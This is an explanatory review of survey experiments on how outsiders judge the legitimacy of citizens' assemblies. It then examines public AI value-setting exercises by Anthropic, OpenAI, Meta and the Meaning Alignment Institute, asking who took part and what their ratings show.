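Outside such experiments, people are more likely to have a general impression of the members than to know percentages. In March 2019, 49 residents of Northern Ireland met for a day in Belfast to discuss whether it should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. For *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*, Pow, van Dijk and Marien (2020) described this event to 1,018 other residents and asked whether the members were "people like me", with similar backgrounds and experiences. On average, respondents rated the members 6.1 out of 10 for similarity and politicians 2.5.

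People who rated the members one point more similar to themselves were on average about 0.65 points more in favour of advisory assemblies and 0.57 points more willing to accept this one's result, both on scales from 0 to 10. The members had on the whole preferred to stay in the United Kingdom, as unionists do. Yet respondents' own views on the union made almost no difference once Pow and colleagues took similarity and several other factors into account, which is striking in a place where people have been killed over the question. This may be partly because academics ran the event and no decision depended on it.

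These figures are correlations, because Pow and colleagues did not randomly vary how similar the members seemed. Liking the idea of an assembly may lead people to picture its members as similar to themselves. The survey also shows that people understand "like me" broadly. Unionists rated the importance of including nationalists at 7.8 out of 10, not far below the 8.7 they gave to including unionists, and nationalists rated including unionists similarly highly. Including politicians scored only 4.3. Pow and colleagues conclude that people mainly want the members to be ordinary citizens, which many voters in British Columbia also wanted.

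Organisers don't necessarily need a lottery to give that impression. Goldberg and colleagues describe another experiment by Pow in Northern Ireland, in which people thought a body of randomly selected citizens was just as legitimate as one made up of citizens chosen by election, or one that mixed citizens with politicians. Jacobs and Kaufmann's American respondents also showed no preference between a mini-public and self-selected citizens. The Stuttgart students, however, rated randomly selected assemblies 0.47 points higher than self-selected ones on the seven-point scale.

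Luxembourg's government convened a climate assembly in 2022. While it was still meeting, researchers surveyed 2,250 residents. All of them read a brief description of the assembly, and most then read one of six accurate facts about its members. Five of the facts were unflattering. For example, 36% of members had no more than an upper secondary education, compared with 46% of the population, and 80% were satisfied with the government, compared with 60%. The sixth fact was that the share of members who held only Luxembourg citizenship exactly matched that of the population.

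None of the facts significantly changed how willing people were to accept the recommendations of such an assembly. Willingness averaged 6.2 out of 10 among people who read no fact about the members, and 6.3 among those who read about the exact match.

An earlier survey of the same people let the researchers separate those who already approved of such assemblies from those who were doubtful or neutral. Among people who were doubtful or neutral, the good news about nationality raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4, while the bad news had no effect, perhaps because they expected it. Those who already approved reacted the opposite way, becoming less willing to accept the recommendations when they learned that the assembly had too few people with little education, too many supporters of the government or too many people with strong environmental views.

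This pattern is plausible but not very secure. It comes from 12 comparisons, six for each group. Four reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Another result resembles the Irish one. Among highly educated respondents, acceptance fell by almost a full point when they read that the assembly had too few people with less education. That comparison had only about 75 people in each group, but in both countries people with degrees seem to have objected to an advantage for their own group.

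### Liking the result

According to Germann and colleagues' summary of earlier research by Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) and others, people tend to call a process fair, and to accept its decision, when they agree with that decision. If so, the surest way to satisfy outsiders is to give more of them what they want. A mini-public may still help. According to the same summary, Werner and Marien (2022) found that people in the Netherlands thought both welcome and unwelcome decisions were fairer when a mini-public had helped to make them.

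It is harder to say whether the procedure or the result matters more. The Irish experiments can't be used to compare them, because everyone in those experiments lost. Goldberg's students rated assemblies higher when the result suited them, but the assembly's powers and size mattered more than the result. This goes against the earlier studies, and the format may be part of the reason. The students read long lists of procedural features, which encouraged them to think about procedure, and the results, a home for asylum seekers and waste charges, weren't actually going to be imposed on them.

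Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, tested the effect of reading what a real group had written. In April 2021, 33 Finns met online for three days to comment on the government's climate plans at the request of the environment ministry. Two months later, Himmelroos and colleagues surveyed 2,992 people about this jury. They varied at random whether respondents read four pieces of information:

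- University researchers had organised the jury for the ministry.
- The members represented the population as well as possible in age, gender, education and place of living.
- They had studied balanced material and questioned seven experts.
- An excerpt from the jury's statement gave its views on food prices.

Only the excerpt increased overall trust in citizens' juries. People who read it gave an average rating of about 5.6 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for those who did not. This effect is real but small. Himmelroos and colleagues' own figures imply that it explains less than 1% of the variation in trust, although they call it very large and say it explains over half. The differences between the 16 versions of the text together explain about 1.3% of the variation, and the excerpt accounts for roughly half of that.

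The description of how the organisers had chosen the members made people slightly more confident that a jury can represent diverse viewpoints and that its statement will influence politicians. These changes did not lead to a general increase in trust.

The excerpt gave the jury's conclusion as well as its reasons, and most people would have liked the conclusion, so their trust may have come from agreeing with the jury rather than from seeing how well it reasoned. The jury wanted to make climate-friendly food cheaper through lower taxes and compensation, without artificially raising the price of anything else. It had criticized some of the ministry's other proposals, and to avoid confusion the researchers chose one that it accepted.

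The excerpt raised trust among people who opposed more ambitious climate policy, though Himmelroos and colleagues found that these people's reaction did not differ significantly from that of other respondents. They suggest that the statement reassured people who feared higher costs. If so, outsiders were responding to the result after all, and mainly wanted it to protect them from a loss. A fairer test of the jury's reasoning would give some people an equally careful statement in favour of a tax on meat.

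### Why describing the design helps in some experiments and not in others

Most details of an assembly's design had no effect on average trust in Finland, Luxembourg, or Már and Gastil's Californian experiment, but such details mattered a good deal in Ireland and Stuttgart. Differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement between their results.

The Irish researchers compared decisions that involved an assembly with decisions by parliament alone. In the other three places, everyone read about some kind of assembly, and only the details varied. Learning that ordinary citizens took part in a decision could easily matter more than learning how organisers chose them. In Finland, where national mini-publics are rare, Himmelroos and colleagues think the idea may have been so new that people had no expectations about its design.

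The large effect of small imbalances in the second Irish experiment still needs explaining. People may assume that an assembly is reasonably balanced until someone tells them otherwise, in which case learning of an imbalance would lower their opinion more than confirmation of balance would raise it. Or a claim of perfect balance may impress them. Comparing the two Irish experiments gives a rough indication of which explanation is right, because both used the same policy and the same question about fairness. In the first, respondents read that the members were randomly selected but saw no figures, and an assembly raised fairness ratings by 1.2 points when parliament followed its advice. In the second, the gain was 1.7 points for an assembly that mirrored the population and about 0.9 for one with a slight surplus. The result without figures falls in between, which suggests that both explanations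 are partly right. But the samples came from different survey companies two years apart, and the margins of error overlap.

A better test would include people who read about the same assembly without any figures. The Lisbon researchers designed such an experiment for *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*. One group reads about an assembly with the class make-up of Lisbon's real one, which leaned towards white-collar workers. A second group reads about an assembly that reflects the city's classes, and a third receives no information about class. The researchers expect people to like assemblies in general but to trust them less when most members are well off.

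Sipma and Jacobs, in *Representativeness of Deliberative Mini-Publics and Perceived Legitimacy*, plan a similar comparison for the 2025 Dutch climate assembly, whose organisers did balance the members' opinions on climate change. Members of that assembly also decided, as far as possible, which experts to invite. In a related experiment, *The Experts the People Want*, Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik tell half their respondents this and tell the other half only that experts informed the members. This could show whether people care who chose the experts. The abstracts for these three projects describe the designs but report no results.

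An experiment's format can also affect whether people respond to random selection. Someone who reads a single description of a randomly selected assembly has nothing to compare it with and may not notice the word "randomly". The Stuttgart students saw two assemblies side by side, so when one was randomly selected and the other was made up of volunteers, the difference was obvious. A conjoint experiment shows what people prefer when they have to compare designs, while a scenario experiment comes closer to showing what they notice when they read about one.

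Some of the researchers also asked about views their texts were unlikely to change. The Irish respondents rated the fairness of the decision they had just read about, while the Finns and Californians answered mostly about such groups in general. In Luxembourg, sceptics and enthusiasts may also have reacted to different facts, which would leave the overall averages almost unchanged.

### What a paragraph in a survey leaves out

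Respondents in these experiments learn about an assembly from a researcher with no apparent stake in it, so they have little reason to doubt that its members mirrored the population when told so. In public life the organiser makes that claim, and opponents of the recommendations may dispute it. Several press articles in Luxembourg called the climate assembly unrepresentative and closed to ordinary citizens. Respondents in the second Irish experiment didn't have to decide whom to believe, so its results show how people respond to facts they accept, not how they respond to an organiser's assurances.

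The researchers also make sure that people think about procedure. Germann and colleagues told the Irish respondents, before they read their scenario, what a citizens' assembly is and that the decision could go to one, because people can't react to a procedure they don't understand. The researchers also excluded anyone who rushed or failed an attention check. But someone who hears on the radio that their taxes are going up gets no such preparation, so the measured effects are probably larger than the same information would produce if people heard it in passing.

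People in these experiments also answer within minutes of reading, usually about a group they had not heard of before. A real assembly on a disputed subject may be in the news for months while parties take sides, members give interviews and the government responds to one recommendation after another. An early impression could fade in that time, or grow stronger once people know which politicians support the result. The Belgian experiment presented the government's refusal as a single clear event, whereas a real government can delay, adopt a weaker version of the recommendations and say it has listened.

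None of these researchers observed whether respondents would obey an unwelcome rule or vote against the politicians who made it, and rating a process as slightly fairer on a survey has no consequences for the respondent. British Columbia's referendum is still the best evidence of how people act, although nobody randomly assigned its voters to hear different things about the assembly.

Outsiders have little knowledge on which to judge even a well-publicised assembly. Luxembourg's prime minister personally promoted the country's climate assembly, and about 70% of the people surveyed had heard of it by the time of the experiment. When the researchers asked three factual questions about it, the average respondent got one right.

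## What have AI value-setting processes measured, and whom did they ask?

AI developers and researchers have asked several thousand people how AI systems should behave, and have sometimes also asked them what they thought of the process. Participants rated it very favourably. The organisers' accounts contain no comparable ratings from outsiders, so they can't show how far participants and outsiders disagree.

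Organisers have described four processes in enough detail to compare:

- Collective Constitutional AI (2023): 1,002 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran it.
- Moral Graph Elicitation (2024): a chatbot interviewed 500 Americans about what matters when an AI answers a difficult question. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, ran it.
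- Meta's Community Forums (since 2022): members of the public discuss proposals in small groups and question experts. Meta runs them with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which specialises in deliberative polls.
- OpenAI's collective alignment survey (2025): about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions.

### How organisers found participants

Meta's 2023 forum took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta and Stanford recruited through the polling company YouGov, whose panels consist of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, give the numbers at each step:

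| Step | People |
|---|---|
| Answered YouGov's first survey | 16,344 |
| Said they were interested in taking part | 5,476 |
| Received an invitation | 3,974 |
| Took part | 1,545 |
| Were interested, but went into the control group instead | 1,502 |
| Completed the control group's second survey | 1,108 |

About a third of the people YouGov surveyed were interested, and 39% of those invited turned up. So only about 13% of those surveyed would both express interest and attend if invited. That is much higher than the 3% who said yes to the G1000's recruiters, but everyone YouGov surveyed had already joined a survey panel.

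YouGov weighted the answers so that participants matched each country's population in age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to the general population. But this weighting can't correct for participants being unusually interested in AI. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 58% of Americans had at least heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. By October, nearly 60% of the forum's American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the discussions began. Chatbots spread quickly in those seven months, but the participants were probably more interested in them than most Americans were.

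Chang and colleagues checked whether participants' opinions were typical by comparing them with the control group's, and found few differences before the event. But the control group had also said they wanted to come, so this compares volunteers with other volunteers. A more demanding check would compare participants with the nearly 11,000 people who told YouGov they were not interested. If the first survey asked those people the same questions about chatbots, the organisers already have the data to measure self-selection directly.

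The other organisers give less detail about who declined. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because they had problems with answer quality when they piloted the task without this filter. To pass, people had to have read news articles about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends. This is a sensible way to get usable answers, but it removed people whom chatbots may still affect and who might have viewed the process differently.

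About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, with others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Japan. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

### What participants did

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, basing seven on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant.

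The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything.

To choose among the rest, they used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, A and B, and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

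Multiplying the share of each group that agrees with a statement favours statements that both groups agree with. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. A statement that 70% of each group agrees with scores 0.49 and ranks higher, even if group A is so large that the first statement has more supporters overall.

The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss. They chose the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then taking public statements from the top of the ranking until they had the same number. This made the two constitutions easier to compare, but the number of ideas in Anthropic's document determined how many of the public's ideas got in. Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.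 For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticise this method because it can produce agreement on statements that give a model little guidance. Their examples from Collective Constitutional AI include "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can both vote for the second statement and still want opposite answers to almost any difficult question.

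In Moral Graph Elicitation, participants considered specific requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what would matter in a good answer, then summarised the result on a "values card". One participant wanted the chatbot to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another wanted it to help her find people with more life experience to talk to.

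Participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. Each judgment links one value to a wiser one, and these links form the "moral graph". The highest-ranked values often came from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, although the researchers had not decided in advance who counted as an expert.

OpenAI also used specific cases. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests. OpenAI chose requests on which reasonable people might differ, and wrote most of the answers to reflect a range of opinions. Participants did not review the Model Spec itself, so OpenAI had to infer what they would think of it.

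People in these three exercises mostly worked alone, whereas Meta's participants talked to each other. In October 2023 they spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, including one that chatbots should use a person's past conversations even if that person doesn't know. They met by video in small groups, on a Stanford platform that managed speaking turns, prompted quiet members and intervened if anyone was rude. Each group also agreed on questions for panels of experts. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend.

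Meta and Stanford have since held three more forums on AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user, in October 2024. Another 1,033 people formed a control group. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, including when the glasses should be allowed to record. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another forum that month, in which Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part. In that forum, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should build and use AI agents.

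### What became of their input

Collective Constitutional AI had the most direct effect on a model. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and language.

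Both were experimental models, so participants had decided much of the content of a constitution but not how Anthropic's commercial products would behave. Anthropic has since written a very different constitution. In their acknowledgements to *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers but do not mention a public exercise.

Klingefjord and colleagues produced a moral graph but left training a model on it for future work, so their participants had no resulting model to judge.

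To compare its participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which OpenAI summarised by saying they "largely agree with the Spec". The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

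The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it sounds. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would match people's choices half the time. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data before OpenAI gave it the Spec, so it may have matched people's choices partly by predicting what they like. A different model might have applied the Spec differently.

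OpenAI rejected some of the changes that its staff and models drafted from the disagreements, for reasons of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered participants' preferences alongside OpenAI's safety policy, changes already under way, and risks that participants had not been asked to consider. For example, someone judging a single persuasive political message might not think about a system that sends millions of them. OpenAI was also less willing to change rules with more authority in the Spec, so participants had the most influence over default behaviour that users can already adjust.

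OpenAI reported which proposals it declined as well as which it adopted, and this made it easier for outsiders to judge how much influence participants had. OpenAI says that many changes to the Model Spec since the first version in 2024 came from public feedback, which includes online forms and published criticism as well as organised exercises like this one.

Meta's descriptions are vaguer. *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, which Meta updated in March 2026, credits the forum with guiding features such as notifications about the use of generative AI. Meta also says the results informed its approach to chatbot memory and helped a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. These claims may well be accurate, but a company that already intended to add notifications could describe a favourable result in the same way. A list of proposals that participants supported and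 Meta rejected would be better evidence about its willingness to listen, but Meta doesn't provide one.

Meta says an earlier forum on bullying in virtual reality played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public virtual worlds. By contrast, Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes what participants wanted, such as having to approve an agent's final action, but names no change that any of the six companies made.

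Participants may hear more about these results than the public does. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* to hold calls with people from every past forum to explain what Meta had done with their input. Outsiders can read about it on Meta's website if they know to look. The calls treat participants well, but they could also widen the gap between what participants and outsiders know. Surveying participants before and after a call would show whether learning how Meta used their input changes their opinion of the forum.

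### What participants said about the process

Klingefjord and colleagues report the clearest ratings of legitimacy. Of the 500 people they consulted, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the resulting graph was fair. They say the second result held even for people whose own value did not come out as the wisest.

How impressive that result is depends on how many participants' values lost. If half lost, and everyone who didn't call the graph fair was in that half, then 78% of the losers (39 of every 50) still thought it was fair. If only a fifth lost, the same assumption gives 45% (9 of every 20). Reporting the losers' answers separately would give the actual share and help show whether people were praising the procedure or the result.

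Klingefjord and colleagues say that a set of values for an AI system is legitimate if the people affected by the model recognise and endorse those values. Their own ratings can't show that this standard is met, because the 89% comes from people who had helped to write and rank the values, while nearly all the people affected by a widely used chatbot would be outsiders. Neither figure shows whether participants thought these 500 people were the right group to consult, or what other Americans would think of the graph.

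Meta's participants mainly rated how valuable the forum was. Chang and colleagues say in their summary that participants in all four countries in 2023 rated the event 8 out of 10 or higher, but in their detailed results they report this only for the small-group discussions. They also report that Brazilians were the most positive, with most of their ratings at 8 or above, which suggests that participants in the other countries rated several parts of the event lower.

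Brazil also had the lowest turnout, with 32% of those invited taking part, compared with 40% to 44% in the other three countries. Four countries are far too few to show what caused this pattern. Perhaps only the most enthusiastic people turned up, but Brazilians were also the most optimistic about AI before the event, and people in some countries give higher ratings to everything.

The organisers sent the second survey only to people who had attended, so the 2,429 people who were invited but did not take part had no chance to say whether they were busy, bored by the topic or suspicious of Meta. Participants rated both Meta and the event, but the results combine these ratings in a single range for each country. A separate score for Meta would have been useful, since people can enjoy a discussion and still distrust the company that paid for it.

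The questions at the 2025 forum on AI glasses were more specific. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), 87% of participants found the event valuable, and more than 90% agreed that the platform gave everyone the opportunity to participate. A majority also thought it tried to ensure that groups considered opposing arguments. But 20% agreed that the platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", a serious complaint about a moderator meant to be neutral.

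Some of that 20% may have meant only that the platform prompted them to consider the other side. But the question concerns something participants could observe, so an outsider can learn more from it than from the 87%. Stanford could compare the recordings of groups that did and did not report this influence.

These questions leave out much of what perceived legitimacy means. A participant might value the weekend because they learned about AI, met people unlike themselves or had a chance to talk, without thinking that Meta should be bound by the results or that people who disagree ought to accept them. The 87% therefore can't be compared directly with, say, the 25% of American voters who would trust a mini-public to make decisions for the public.

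The published results of Collective Constitutional AI contain no ratings of the process. The website had a feedback form for participants who had a bad experience, and Huang and colleagues say they received no such complaints. This is weak evidence of satisfaction, because people who are mildly annoyed by a website usually leave without complaining.

Huang and colleagues instead treat agreement among participants as a promising sign for legitimacy. They scored how divisive each statement was as 1 minus the gap between the share of participants who agreed and the share who disagreed. If 80% agree and 5% disagree, the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, which was the median across statements. They argue that when division is this low, groups are less likely to reject the principles for leaving out their views.

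That is plausible for the participants, but people can agree with a rule without accepting how it was made. A person can want chatbots to avoid racist remarks and still think a private company has no right to decide what counts as racist. The same applies to the 80% agreement in OpenAI's survey. The published results cover which answers people preferred, not whether they thought the survey was fair or OpenAI should have the final say.

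### Who else was asked, and about what

The control groups in Meta's forums are the most promising source of outsiders' views. In 2023 they were people who had expressed interest but were not invited, much like the Brussels volunteers who missed out. They completed surveys at the same times as participants but did not see the briefing materials or join any discussion.

The organisers surveyed participants and control groups to find out whether the discussions had changed people's opinions about AI. The published comparisons cover the two groups' backgrounds and their ratings of the proposals. Ratings of the 2023 and 2025 events come only from participants, and the results do not include the control groups' opinions of the forums.

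The organisers could have found out at little expense by showing both groups the same half-page account of the forum, including Meta's role, and asking whether the process was fair and whether Meta should follow the results. They would also have needed to survey the 61% of invited people who did not attend, since the control group includes many people who would not have attended either.

Participants in the forum on AI glasses and members of its control group seem to have started from similar positions. Before the event, their answers differed significantly on only two of roughly 30 questions, about as many as chance would produce. Participants were slightly more opposed to letting the AI assistant decide how people could use the glasses at work or in private. A similar control group could therefore provide a reasonable comparison for ratings of the process, at least among people willing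 to complete both surveys.

In two other exercises, people who had not taken part judged some of the results. Huang and colleagues paid American raters to talk to pairs of models and choose the better response, collecting 500 comparisons for each pair. The raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the model trained on the public's constitution and the one trained on Anthropic's, and a barely significant difference in harmlessness. They were judging the models' responses and didn't have to consider who should write a constitution.

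OpenAI's researchers came closer to testing whether one group's rules suit another. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) scored new answers using the criteria that participants in the 2025 survey had written and rated. They then asked 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries to rank those answers. In both groups, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

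The criteria predicted newcomers' choices about as well as those of the people who had helped to write them. This is encouraging for output legitimacy, although 60% leaves a lot of disagreement in both groups. The newcomers had also agreed to join an OpenAI study, and they were asked to rank answers, not to judge how the company had obtained or used the criteria. OpenAI reached 685 of its original participants again, so it could also have shown them its proposed changes to the Model Spec and asked whether these matched what they had meant.

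None of this meets the two conditions that Ovadya and colleagues set for the public's side of legitimacy, which are that people know about a process and believe it is legitimate. To measure both, researchers would have to ask a random sample of the public whether they had heard of, say, Meta's Community Forums, describe the forums to those who hadn't, and then ask everyone whether they thought the forums were legitimate.

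So few people have probably heard of these processes that a normal opinion poll would find too few such people to study. If 2% of Americans had heard of a process, a poll of 1,000 would include about 20 of them. Some people who said they had heard of it would be mistaken, like the 2% of Scots who said they had volunteered for an assembly that took no volunteers. Researchers could estimate such errors by also asking about an invented process and counting how many people claim to have heard of it.

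Developers can run a large enough survey. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans for its Public Record, a study of attitudes to AI that the company plans to repeat. If 2% of people had heard of the process, a sample of that size would include more than 1,000 of them. Asking a few questions about who should decide an AI system's values, and about one real attempt to involve the public, would produce the first large set of outsiders' ratings to compare with the participants' 89%.

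James Fishkin, the director of the Stanford lab, said of its 2025 forum that "we're building trust", but the announcement gave no figures for trust among either participants or the public. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said that more companies would join its next industry-wide forum later in 2026. That forum would be another opportunity to ask participants, the control group and a random sample of the public the same questions about fairness, and the answers would test Fishkin's claim.

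| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What became of it | Participants' ratings of the process | Outsiders' ratings of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Proposed principles and voted on them | Anthropic trained an experimental model | None reported | None reported; paid raters compared the models |
| Meta forum on chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Discussed and rated 38 proposals | Meta says it informed notifications, memory and defaults | Small-group discussions above 8 out of 10 in every country | None reported; 1,108 controls rated the proposals |
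| Moral Graph Elicitation, 2024 | 500 Americans | Described their values and compared them with others' | A moral graph, with no model trained on it | 89.1% felt well represented; 89% thought the graph fair | None reported |
| Meta forum on AI agents, 2024 | 887 people in five countries | Discussed and rated proposals | Meta promised to publish updates | None in the published summary | None in the published summary; 1,033 controls completed both surveys |
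| OpenAI collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked answers and rated criteria | OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others | None reported | None reported; 297 new people later ranked answers |
| Meta forum on AI glasses, 2025 | 319 Americans | Discussed and rated proposals | No resulting change reported | 87% found it valuable; 20% said the platform sometimes tried to influence opinions | None reported; controls rated the proposals |
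| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Discussed and rated uses of AI agents | No resulting change named | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |

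## Do findings about citizens' assemblies carry over to AI companies?

AI developers have not published outsiders' ratings of their public exercises, so predictions of outsiders' views have to come from research on citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. Those predictions could be wrong because the settings differ in several ways. The organiser is a company with a commercial interest in the result, and without the exercise its own staff would decide, rather than elected politicians. The people affected live in many countries and can't easily check whether their input changed the model. AI may also run or summarise the discussion.

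### Who should moderate Facebook?

Social media companies also make rules about speech for people who had no say in them. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 93 American Facebook users judged decisions to remove a post or leave it up. Each person saw one decision by a paid contractor, one by an algorithm, one by a panel of experts and one by a "digital jury" of Facebook users. The researchers had invented the decisions but said so only at the end. Participants rated their satisfaction with the decision, their trust in the process, its fairness, whether Facebook should keep using it and whether it should have the authority to decide. The five ratings added up to a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

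Pan and colleagues expected the jury to do best because it represents users and is only loosely connected to the company. Instead, the expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 higher than the algorithm. The jury scored 0.7 points lower than the contractors. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error allows the jury an advantage over the contractors of only about half a point.

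Many of the participants, who were Facebook users, were suspicious of other users. Of the 24 people who named the jury as the least trustworthy process, 13 said its members would apply their own beliefs, and nine said random selection was not enough of a check on who served. One complained that jurors "are randomly chosen and could be just about anybody".

Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement raised the legitimacy score by about 1.9 points, slightly more than the gap between the expert panel and the algorithm. Part of this effect arises because one of the five questions behind the score asked about satisfaction with the decision, but the researchers found consistent results when they analysed the questions separately. They had also chosen posts that divided people in an earlier survey, so agreement would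 probably matter less for a rule that nearly everyone supports, such as one against racist remarks.

Jurors in this experiment applied existing rules to individual posts, whereas participants in an AI developer's exercise help write the rules. People might want experts to judge whether a post breaks a misinformation rule but still want the public to help decide what the rule should be. The result also comes from one small sample of online workers.

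### Does it matter that a company is in charge?

All four processes belonged to Facebook, so the experiment can't show how people would have rated the same jury under a government or a university. In their comments, a quarter of participants thought contractors would carry out the platform's agenda, and 16% worried about the platform's biases entering the algorithm, but only 2% said anything similar about the experts or the jury. These comments suggest that a company may be able to reduce suspicion of its motives by letting outside people decide. In most AI value-setting processes, however, outside people only advise and the company decides, so the suspicion could return.

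Moving the exercise out of the company is another possible remedy. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in AI decisions. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. That might make a process more independent, but Pan and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that outsiders would value this much. Fewer than one in ten people who chose the expert panel or the jury as the most impartial process mentioned independence as a reason.

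People's opinion of an organiser may still affect their opinion of everything it runs. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study that found "trust transfer" between local government, political leaders and the AI systems that governments use. If the same happens with companies, someone who distrusts Meta would rate its forum lower however well Stanford's researchers ran it. An experiment could test this by describing the same forum to everyone and changing only the organiser's name.

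### When the alternative is a decision by staff

In the Irish experiments, people compared an assembly with a parliament they had elected. Chatbot users never elected the staff who write the chatbot's rules, so they might welcome public involvement more. But they might also see less need for it if they think engineers and policy specialists know what they are doing.

Government agencies are a useful comparison because unelected officials write many of their rules. In *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, Feinstein and Walters report experiments with 5,805 people. In the first, Americans read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering whether to raise the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Some read only that the agency wrote the policy and published it. Others read that it first did one or more of the following:

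- It invited comments from anyone interested, as American agencies normally must.
- It also sought out groups that might not have responded, and waited until it had a balanced set of comments.
- It asked an official called a "public advocate" to comment on behalf of the public.
- It brought together airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers, and adopted their proposal if they could agree on one.
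- It gathered "ordinary people from all walks of life" to study the evidence and vote, then considered their views.

People rated the agency on qualities such as accountability, legitimacy and responsiveness to the public. Most of these procedures, including the mini-public, raised its ratings compared with a decision by staff alone, although the agency had promised only to consider the mini-public's views. The ordinary invitation to comment had the weakest effect. This is the best evidence that public involvement can improve outsiders' opinion of rules made by unelected staff. It also suggests that an online feedback form, which OpenAI uses alongside its organised exercises, would improve a company's standing less than a discussion among people with different views.

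In a second experiment, people chose between pairs of procedures that differed in how the agency involved the public and how long it took to make the rule. Up to a point, they preferred the more popular forms of involvement even when these added years to the process. An AI company that releases several models a year could not wait that long for each one, but it could run a long process for its general principles and update the details more often.

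These results might be weaker for AI companies than for agencies. American law requires an agency to consider the comments it receives, and people who object to a rule can challenge it in court. An AI company can usually break a promise to consider the public's views without legal consequences, so respondents might trust the promise less.

In this setting, consulting experts can also add at least as much perceived legitimacy as consulting the public. Feinstein and Walters mention an earlier experiment by Feinstein in which relying on subject-matter experts raised an agency's perceived legitimacy more than inviting public comments did. Facebook users preferred experts too. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, people who saw an assembly's members as similar to themselves were more willing to accept its result. People may see ordinary citizens as more legitimate decision-makers than politicians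 but less legitimate than specialists. If so, the comments Anthropic sought from outside experts on its constitution could impress outsiders as much as a public vote would.

People could also think differently about binding powers where there are no elections. If they resist binding mini-publics because they want the final word to stay with someone voters can remove, that reason doesn't apply to an AI company, whose policy team nobody can vote out. This might make people readier to let a panel bind the company, but no experiment has tested this yet.

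### Consultation that barely changes the text

Governments have often asked the public to help write a document of principles. In *Elite Fractures, Public Capture*, Martin (2025) found that governments had consulted the public on 121 (40%) of 300 national constitutions that came into force between 1974 and 2021. Most of these consultations probably changed little. According to Hirschl and Hudson, in *A Fair Process Matters*, public participation rarely has much effect on a constitution's text, and matters mainly where political parties are weak or not involved. Constitutions are therefore a good case for testing whether consultation can increase legitimacy even when it has little influence on the text.

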